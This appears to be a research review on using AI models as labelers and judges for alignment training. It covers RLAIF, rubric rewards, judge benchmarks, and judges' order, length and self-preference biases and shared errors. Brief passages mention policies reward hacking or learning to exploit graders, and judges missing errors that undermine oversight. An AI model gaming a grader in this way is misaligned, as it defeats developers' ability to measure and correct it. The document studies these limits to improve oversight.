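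Others have argued for smaller labelers. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) proposes training a weak model on a labeled dataset and having it label a much larger dataset, on the grounds that the strongest models may not give much better feedback on some tasks. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) has the labeler answer the question itself, criticise the other answers by comparing them with its own, and then choose among them. The paper reports that feedback from Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters considerably improved policies. This method could fail on questions the labeler gets wrong, since it would then mark down correct answers for differing from its own.

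Most of this evidence comes from chat and summaries, where even a small model can often tell which answer is better. A larger labeler could matter much more on tasks that a small one can't judge at all. Song and colleagues' maths experiments suggest that such tasks exist, since the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers.

### Is the labeler just passing on its own ability?

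Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, offered another explanation for the success of RLAIF. Developers of open models often trained them to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step may have helped only because it was the first to use GPT-4. If so, training the model to imitate GPT-4's answers from the start could give the same benefit.

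To test this, Sharma and colleagues trained several open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, on the same set of requests in three ways:

- The model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the requests.
- The model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, and then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%.
- The model imitated GPT-4's answers to all the requests.

The preference step used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair without a separate reward model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with an older model's answers to the same 805 new instructions.

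Training on GPT-4's preferences improved every model over imitating GPT-3.5 alone, often by more than 10 percentage points, though the smallest Llama gained much less. But imitating GPT-4's answers worked as well or better for every model. When the researchers also used GPT-4's answers for the initial 10%, adding its preferences gave little or no benefit over imitating it throughout. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

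This is strong evidence about these models because the test favoured AI feedback. The same model, with the same prompt, supplied the preferences and judged the results, so a policy trained on those preferences should have had an advantage. The researchers also included the imitated model's answers in the preference pairs because this worked better than using only the policy's own answers.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result by the limited range of answers a weak policy produces. In the standard theory of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer according to

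new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the policy gives an excellent answer (reward 1.0) once in a million attempts and a mediocre one (reward 0.5) half the time. If β is 0.1, training makes the excellent answer about 148 times more likely relative to the mediocre one, but it remains over 3,000 times rarer. Imitation can teach the excellent answer directly. A lower β would strengthen the effect of the reward, but also the risk of reward hacking.

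The ability of the model being trained mattered too, and better preference data did not make up for a weaker starting model. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when it learned from preferences about its own answers, and 68.5% when it learned from preferences about Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached only 45.0% with preferences about its own answers and 47.6% with preferences about Mistral 7B's.

This objection applies to Google's main experiment, in which a large labeler trained a much smaller policy. Lee and colleagues themselves compare training a reward model on AI labels to distillation, the transfer of a larger model's abilities to a smaller one. They did not test whether imitating PaLM 2 Large would have worked as well. But the objection does not explain their result for helpful dialogue with direct scoring, where the labeler and the starting policy were exactly the same model. Human raters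 still preferred the trained policy to the original in 66% of comparisons. No stronger model had supplied answers or preferences, so the policy must have gained something from the feedback itself.

Sharma and colleagues did not conclude that human feedback is unnecessary, since people may recognise a detailed, accurate answer without having the time or knowledge to write one. They also expected AI feedback to work better if the policy produced a wider range of answers and the labels were good. Their proposed alternative, imitating a stronger model, is not available to the developer of the strongest model.

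### AI-graded rubrics

More recent methods often have the labeler check an answer against a rubric, a list of specific criteria, instead of giving one overall verdict. A model can also write the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model receives a question and a reference answer and writes criteria with different weights. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which an answer fails, optional ones cover matters such as style, and others describe common mistakes. The prompt includes a note that the reference answer may be incomplete, so the rubric can include points missing from that answer.

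*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses rubrics to train models that search for evidence and write research reports. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the researchers divide the score by 4 and take a weighted average. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report scores 4, 2 and 0 on them. Its rubric reward is

(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6 ≈ 0.67

The rubric score makes up half the total reward. Format and citation quality count for 20% each, and the use of search tools for 10%. If the rubric contributes 0.33 and the report gets full marks for format and search but half marks for citations, its total is 0.33 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.73. The researchers give the rubric the largest weight because they regard it as the main signal about content. A rise in the total reward would not confirm this, since any of the four parts could be responsible.

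Some criteria don't need an AI judge's opinion. For these, the judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) only extracts the relevant value from the model's answer and passes it to a scoring program. It is instructed not to judge whether the value is correct. This limits what the judge can get wrong, although it may still extract the wrong value. When the judge has a correct answer to compare with, it gives a short reason and then a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

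A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect because developers can see which criterion an answer failed. But an error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the reward, and policies can learn to exploit the grader. To find out whether a stronger grader helps, researchers would need to train policies on the same rubrics with graders of different strengths, then evaluate the answers using human raters or an independent test.

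### Combining human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label cost $0.67, about 11 times as much. These estimates leave out the cost of training raters and setting up the labeler.

As with raters, collecting more labels reduces random error but not bias. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, while an AI labeler prefers it only 45% of the time. With 1,000 AI labels, a developer could estimate the labeler's rate to within about 3 percentage points. With 100,000, the margin would be about 0.3 points, but the estimate would still be around 45%. The developer could find the 15-point gap by collecting human labels for some of the same pairs.

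*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers how to combine a small set of human labels with a larger set of AI labels. It defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer an answer and the probability that the AI labeler does. This bias can vary between pairs of answers, so one correction for the whole dataset may not be enough. Liu and colleagues note that many systems still use some human supervision to keep AI labels close to people's judgments.

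*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human labels in this way to train a family of reward models. People first check a small, varied set of preference pairs under a strict protocol. Language models then label more pairs, guided by those human preferences. This stage collects about a million pairs, especially ones similar to those that the current reward model gets wrong or judges with low confidence. The next stage selects further data without more human work, using two reward models to check that the labels are consistent. One of these is trained only on labels that people verified.

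Simply adding AI labels to human ones may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both, the resulting policy beat the baseline in 71% of comparisons, compared with 74% when they used human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant. They suggested using far more AI labels than human ones, or training with AI feedback first and then collecting human preferences on the improved policy's answers. The second approach would reserve people's time for what AI feedback had not already improved. In areas such as medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues still recommended that trained human experts set the standard.

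## Do stronger models judge answers more accurately?

On fixed tests, larger models usually judge answers more accurately than smaller models from the same family. Reasoning models do better still when the answers concern logic or code. Training also matters, and better training improved one small judge's score more than a ninefold increase in size improved another's. Judges also tend to do poorly on questions they can't answer themselves.

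### Agreement with raters and agreement with an answer key

A fixed test consists of questions, answers written in advance, and labels marking the best answer to each question. The labels come from raters, an answer key, or a program.

Even an excellent judge can't get close to 100% accuracy when it is scored against raters' labels, because raters disagree with each other. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a preference dataset from Anthropic. If each rater sides with the majority with the same probability on every pair, that probability must be about 75% to produce 63% agreement, since 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would then match a single rater's label only about 75% of the time.

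Collecting several ratings per answer reduces this noise, but some questions have no single right rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) finds that if researchers reduce the ratings on such questions to one label each and pick the judge that agrees most with those labels, that judge can perform as much as 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. Judges trained on people's labels also inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

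*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with experts on too few decisions to establish that the model judges as well as an expert. Experts agreed with the model on 23 of 32 decisions about whether an AI system's work was at least as good as the alternative. That is 72%, higher than the 64.7% the paper cites for agreement between people on related judgments, but with only 32 decisions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 85%.

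### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, wanted labels that did not depend on raters. They argue that a judge should put correctness before style, and that people short of time may choose the longer or more plausible answer when a question is hard. They built their test as follows:

1. They collected hard questions with an answer key or program tests.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
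3. An automatic check and a second model marked the answers. The researchers dropped answers on which the two disagreed, usually because a correct answer had an unexpected format.
4. They kept questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a right answer with a wrong one.

This produced 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on maths and 42 on programming. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so their style is little help in judging which is better.

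Each judge sees each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and gets no credit if it contradicts itself. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for guessing, but a judge that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, because it would have to be right twice. A judge that always chose the first answer would score zero. A low score can therefore mean that a judge is inconsistent as well as often wrong.

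| Family | Accuracy, from smaller to larger model |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 40.9%; 70B: 52.3%; 405B: 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | mini: 50.0%; full model: 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash: 39.7%; Pro: 47.1% |
| o1 | mini: 65.7%; preview: 75.4% |

The larger model did better in every family, although with 350 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, scored highest at 80.9%. Among models without built-in reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 64.3%.

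Tan and colleagues made 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy fell to 44.8% on these, because the method selects questions on which the answering model is unreliable. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 56.6% to 53.9%, even though it was no longer judging its own answers. The researchers suggest that a stronger model writes pairs that are harder to tell apart. However, 57% of the new pairs concern knowledge, compared with 44% of the old ones, and GPT-4o scored lowest in that category. If its accuracy in each category had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have lowered its score by about one point. The rest of the drop, less than two points, is too small to attribute confidently to harder answers with samples this size.

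### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, cover a wider range of tasks. Their test has 1,865 questions, most of them unpublished requests from real users. Nearly every question comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The final score is the average over six categories:

- factual accuracy
- precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u"
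- maths
- safety, meaning whether an answer rightly complies or refuses
- focus, meaning whether an answer stays on topic
- ties, where several answers are equally good

A tie question has several correct answers. For example, it might ask for a colour of the rainbow. The judge should score every correct colour above every incorrect one, without strongly favouring red over green.

The labels vary in reliability. Programs check whether answers follow the precise instructions, and the researchers checked every maths question by hand. The factual labels depend on two language models agreeing, and people only spot-checked them, so a mistake that both models made could end up in the labels.

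Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, got the highest score that Malik and colleagues report, 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Gemini did much better than the Skywork model at maths (89.8% against 77.6%) but much worse at detecting off-topic answers (80.5% against 98.4%).

Differences between models in the same family were mostly small. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.8 points higher than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.1, and the best 70-billion-parameter model scored 76.1%, compared with 72.8% for the best 8-billion-parameter model.

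Training made a larger difference in Skywork's case. Its earlier reward model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 73.1%, 11 points below the new version of the same size. The improvement most likely came from a much larger and more carefully checked preference dataset. Similarly, on JudgeBench, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Skywork had trained as a judge scored 53.4%, slightly above the ordinary 70B model. However, training does not guarantee a good judge. JudgeLM-33B, which started from an older model, scored only 35.7%.

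The underlying model matters most when the judge needs a particular skill. Malik and colleagues' reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B did better on maths than those based on Llama models ten times as large. Qwen is strong at maths, and the reward models evidently kept some of that ability.

### How accurate are newer judges?

Researchers often change these two tests, so newer scores are difficult to compare with the originals. *RM-OPD* (2026) turns each RewardBench 2 question into three separate comparisons, which raises the score for guessing from 25% to 50%. It also uses only 163 JudgeBench pairs, 90 on maths and 73 on programming, leaving out knowledge, one of the hardest categories. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the ties from RewardBench 2 and sets aside another 500 questions to develop its method. A higher score in either paper may just reflect an easier test.

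*Reasoning Jury* (2026) asks recent models to find faulty steps in solutions from a benchmark called Hard2Verify, and gives them a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71.2) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.5). Opus was usually right when it reported an error, but it found only 62.5% of the errors. It scored just 2.5 points higher than Sonnet and 10.2 points lower than GPT-5.4, so a model's price or place in a product range is a poor guide to how well it judges.

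In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), judges check legal research against a list of requirements, and legal experts check the same work. The paper reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa for Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.726, and GPT-5.4's was 0.715. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of items and the experts passed 67.7%, so they would agree on about 56% by chance. If those pass rates are for the same items as the kappa, GPT-5.4 and the experts agreed on about 87% of them.

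The researchers chose GPT-5.4 despite its slightly lower kappa because its errors were more balanced. For every item it wrongly passed, it wrongly failed about 1.3, compared with more than three for Gemini. Two judges with nearly the same kappa can give very different results, because a report succeeds only if it passes every item. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good items at random, a perfect report judged on ten items has a 60% chance of passing.

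### Reasoning before the verdict

The clearest evidence that reasoning helps comes from o3-mini, because users can change how much it reasons without changing the model. Its accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 70.6% at low reasoning effort to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. For comparison, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters raised Llama 3.1's score by 16 points.

Most of the gain came from problems a judge can work through. From the low to the high setting, accuracy rose from 69% to 90% on reasoning and from 83% to 100% on programming, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge. This fits Song and colleagues' results for trivia questions, where checking added little.

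Reasoning seems to help less with ordinary requests. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the researchers' own company, on 300 questions from the original RewardBench, which covers chat and safety as well as reasoning. R1 did worse than a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that the researchers had trained as a judge. The two models differ in training as well as in reasoning, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless for such questions. On JudgeBench, R1 scored 73.1%, higher than every model without built-in reasoning that Tan and colleagues tested.

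Asking a model to reason is also no substitute for training. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose between answers to the same instruction, and counted a choice as correct if it matched the one people had made. The models averaged 71.2% accuracy when they had to explain their thinking before deciding, and 72.3% when they gave only a verdict.

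### Asking the same judge several times

Liu and colleagues also tried using more computation to repeat judgments. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, writes principles suited to the question, critiques the answers under those principles and scores each answer from 1 to 10. In the last stage of training, when the judge compared several answers, it received a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

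At test time, the researchers run the judge up to 32 times, shuffle the answers each time and add up the scores. If two answers get scores of 7 and 7, then 8 and 6, then 6 and 7, the totals are 21 and 20, so the first answer wins even though one judgment was a tie and another favored the second answer. The researchers can also use a second model, the meta reward model, to estimate which judgments are sound and count only the better half.

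| Judgments per question | All scores added | Only the better half added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | not applicable |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

These are averages over four benchmark scores. The gain from using 32 judgments looks larger in the table than it is, because the first row uses one randomly sampled judgment. A single judgment scored 69.9% when the judge always chose the most probable next word. Compared with that, 32 judgments added only 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the meta reward model.

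Repetition would help far more if the judge's mistakes were independent. Seven independent verdicts, each with a 68% chance of being right, give a correct majority about 85% of the time. The judge evidently tends to repeat its mistakes on the same answers. Disagreement among raters probably also limits the score, since some labels record people's preferences.

On the original RewardBench, adding up 32 judgments raised the 27-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 86.0% to 88.5%, about the same as a single judgment from a 671-billion-parameter model. With the meta reward model, eight judgments were enough to outperform the larger model.

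Liu and colleagues conclude that repeated judging can be more effective than using a larger model, but it doesn't necessarily take less compute. If compute grows in proportion to parameters and the judgments are equally long, 32 runs of the small model take as much compute as one run of a model with 864 billion parameters. The large model also uses only part of its network for each word, so a run takes less compute than its size suggests. The smaller judge's main advantage is that it needs less memory.

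Wang and colleagues sample repeatedly from a reward model that can give the same answer different scores. The range of scores can reflect disagreement between people, and averaging more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's average score. Repeated sampling would not help with an ordinary reward model, which always gives the same answer the same score.

### Can a judge assess an answer it could not have written?

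The case for AI judges depends partly on the idea that checking an answer is easier than solving the problem. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves.

| Model | Solving, all questions | Judging, all questions | Solving, maths | Judging, maths | Solving, programming | Judging, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
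| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the four models judged answers about as accurately as they solved problems, and the better solvers were usually the better judges. All four were more accurate at judging maths answers than at solving maths problems, but on programming they were better at solving than judging. A model that can write a working program may still fail to spot why someone else's program doesn't work, especially if it can't run the code.

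The match between solving and judging scores is inexact. A judge picks from two answers, while a solver may face ten options or have to write a program from scratch, so equal percentages do not mean equal skill. GPT-4o's solving score also partly reflects the test's design, which includes only questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. With 42 programming questions, a 14-point difference is six questions. Still, these results show little sign that judging was much easier than solving, as it would have to be for a weak model to supervise a much stronger one reliably.

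A model can use its ability to solve problems when judging by writing its own answer before it compares the others. A prompt with this instruction raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 50.9% to 56.6%, but the prompt also included an instruction to analyze both answers, which may explain part of the gain.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge that doesn't know the answer might do better if given it. Shi and colleagues tested this on five sets of answers to instructions, conversations and requests for summaries. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer for each request, and 11 weaker judges saw it while comparing two other answers. Their average accuracy was 72.3% with a basic prompt and no reference, and 79.1% with a reference and detailed instructions for using it.

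Better instructions explain part of this increase. Shi and colleagues also wrote an improved prompt without a reference, which makes it possible to separate the two effects for individual judges:

| Judge | Basic prompt | Improved prompt, no reference | Detailed prompt with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
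| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

Llama 3 8B gained 17.4 points in total, 12.2 of them from the improved prompt. Shi and colleagues report an average of 73.7% across judges with that prompt, which would mean the reference added 5.4 points. However, their figures for the individual judges average 75.8%, and by those figures the reference added about 4 points.

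Weaker judges gained more from the reference. With the improved prompt, Llama 3.1 70B led the 8B model by 13.8 points, but the reference reduced that lead to 6.5 points. A good reference can therefore partly make up for a judge's smaller size.

The judge also needs instructions for using the reference. When the researchers added GPT-4o's answer to a prompt with little guidance on how to use it, the judges' average accuracy was 74.0%, hardly more than the 73.3% they achieved with references they had written themselves.

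The labels in these experiments were people's choices, so the results do not show that the judges became better at recognising correct answers in general. The reference may also have led judges to favour the kind of answer GPT-4o writes. The instructions told judges to discourage content that went beyond the reference, which could penalise an answer for being better than GPT-4o's. For the hardest questions, there may be no stronger model to write the reference. Shi and colleagues report that references edited by people also helped frontier judges, but then people have to do the difficult part of the work.

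### When the judge selects the answers

Whether a test score predicts a judge's usefulness depends on how developers use the judge. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each question, using questions from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. Models with higher RewardBench 2 scores generally picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

But when the researchers used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning, higher scores did not reliably lead to better policies. Reward models with scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies, as long as they suited the policy. Some top-scoring reward models produced worse policies, mainly because they started from a different model than the policy did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench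 and training results among the best reward models.

The answers in a fixed test also differ from the answers a judge rewards during training. Training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, whereas nobody wrote the test answers to please that judge. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and a policy solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge accepts 95 of the 100 right answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About two-thirds of the answers it rewards are therefore wrong, even though 98% of its verdicts are correct.

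## Which biases and shared errors remain in stronger judges?

Stronger judges are usually less affected by the order in which they see two answers, but some recent models still clearly favour one position. Much of judges' apparent preference for their own answers comes from difficulty with the question. As models have improved, their mistakes have become more alike, so one model is less likely to catch another's.

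### The order of the answers

A judge has an order bias if it tends to pick the first answer, or the second, regardless of content. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of this bias. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, so that the two answers would be similar. All three judges tested, Claude v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed a strong order bias, and most favoured the first answer.

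Researchers test for order bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs without declaring a tie, and swapping the order changes the winner in 20 of them, a flip rate of 20%. If the judge chose whichever answer came first in all 20 pairs, then 120 of its 200 verdicts, or 60%, went to the first answer. That is an order bias of 10 percentage points above an even split. If it favoured the first answer in ten of those pairs and the second in the other ten, its order bias would be zero, but its verdicts on the 20 pairs would be just as unreliable.

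*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured order bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons that people have also judged. The table shows some of the results alongside the same judges' agreement with the JudgeBench answer key, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Order bias (percentage points) | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 0.29 |
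| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.88 |

Order bias averaged 3.6 points among the ten judges that Norman and colleagues class as frontier-generation and 6.2 points among the other eleven. But OpenAI's main models became more accurate on JudgeBench from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 while their order bias nearly doubled. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so GPT-5.4 might do better in normal use.

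Greater capability helps judges most clearly on hard questions. Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13% to 38%, while the rates for the two most accurate judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by about 40%.

Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal order bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict each time. Qwen 3 8B had the largest order bias of the 21 judges, yet it scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdict when asked again.

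The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which this raised a judge's consistency from about 60% to 85%. It doubles the number of judgments, and it doesn't show which answer is better when the two verdicts conflict. Researchers often count such pairs as ties, which removes the bias but yields no preference on the pairs the judge finds hardest.

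### Length

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested for this by adding repetition to 23 answers that contained numbered lists. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models argued opposite sides of a question in 100, 200 or 300 words, and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, favoured longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones.

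Measurements from 2026 conflict on whether length still biases judges. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) had judges that handle images as well as text compare an answer with a wordier version that meant the same thing. These judges were even more vulnerable to length than to order.

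Comparing an answer with a wordier version of itself isolates length bias better than correlating scores with length across ordinary answers, because the two versions differ only in wording. Ordinary answers also differ in quality, so if the longer ones happen to be worse, a biased judge's scores can still show no correlation with length. Norman and colleagues also used only one prompt, and they warn against concluding that the problem is solved.

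Developers can correct win rates for length, as Google's researchers did when they compared human and AI feedback. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias varies between model families, so a correction that suits one company's judge may not suit another's.

### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues suspected that judges favour answers they wrote themselves, but had too little data to tell. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) defined self-preference as a model scoring its own text higher than text that people consider equally good. They studied news summaries and found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text.

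A strong model often should prefer its own answer, because its answer is often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used maths, knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. The researchers then looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family on maths, averaged over the seven opponents:

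| Judge size (parameters) | Picked the right answer | Was right when it picked its own | Picked its own when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 54% | 84% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 83% | 94% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 74% | 95% | 60% |
| 32 billion | 91% | 98% | 71% |
| 72 billion | 92% | 97% | 86% |

When the largest model picked its own answer, that choice was nearly always right. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to prefer their own answer when it is wrong.

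The 86% probably exaggerates this. It is an average that gives each of the seven opponents equal weight, and five of them were much weaker models, such as Llama 3.2 1B. The 72-billion-parameter model would rarely be wrong on a problem that one of these got right, so the 100% it scored against each of the five may rest on very few problems. Against GPT-4o, it picked its own wrong answer 53% of the time. The smaller Qwen judges, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, did so 36%, 51%, 23% and 33% of the time, with no steady trend.

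Judges may also favor their own wrong answers for a simpler reason than self-preference. A model that got a question wrong is likely to misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If, for example, a judge gives its own wrong answer a 40% chance of being better than the right one and gives the other model's wrong answer 35%, only the 5-point difference can be self-preference.

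They applied this control to four earlier experiments. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those experiments had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was not evenly spread. The next table shows Qwen2.5 judges on open-ended requests where a panel of three other models had rated the judge's own answer as worse.

| Judge size (parameters) | Probability given to its own worse answer | Part left after the control (percentage points) |
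|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was evidently guessing. Larger judges less often wrongly favoured their own answers, but more of this error was specific to answers they had written. Self-preference in this stricter sense therefore grew with size.

Some of that growth may still reflect quality. Roytburg and colleagues required only that the judge's answer and its replacement had both lost to the same third answer. A 32-billion-parameter judge's losing answer may be better than its replacement, in which case the judge would be right to give it more credit.

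Judges pick their own wrong answers less often when they reason before the verdict, though perhaps not because reasoning makes them more impartial. Chen and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge picked its own wrong maths answer 71% of the time without reasoning and 56% with step-by-step reasoning. A version trained to reason at length did so 35% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning reduced self-preference once they applied their control. The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps a judge find the right answer, which also makes it less likely to pick its own wrong one.

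### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using a different model as judge removes self-preference in the narrow sense, but the two models can still make the same mistakes. The judge may then accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two models by how much more often they choose the same option on multiple-choice questions than their accuracy would predict. The measure uses the formula for Cohen's kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement.

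Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. For questions with k options, chance agreement is therefore

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The first part covers cases in which both are right, and the second covers cases in which both happen to pick the same wrong option. If two models each give the right option 80% on average and there are four options, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Independent models score 0 and models that always confidently choose the same option score 1.

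Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

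Part of this correlation exists because strong judges resemble strong models, whose answers deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was 0.60 for the smallest Qwen judge and 0.42 for the largest, and 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B, but it was the same for both Gemma judges. Larger judges therefore seem less affected, though none was free of the bias.

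Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The researchers did not establish that similarity causes judges to give higher marks, because they could not make a model less similar without also making it less capable. Their measure covers only multiple-choice questions, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

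### Panels of judges

Developers can ask several judges and accept an answer only if every judge accepts it. This helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept a wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If their errors are identical, all three accept it 20% of the time, the same rate as a single judge.

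Real panels lie somewhere between fully independent and fully shared verdicts. If the three judges give one shared verdict on a quarter of the wrong answers and independent verdicts on the rest, they all accept 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.8% = 5.6% of the wrong answers. That is much lower than a single judge's 20%, but seven times the 0.8% expected if all their verdicts were independent.

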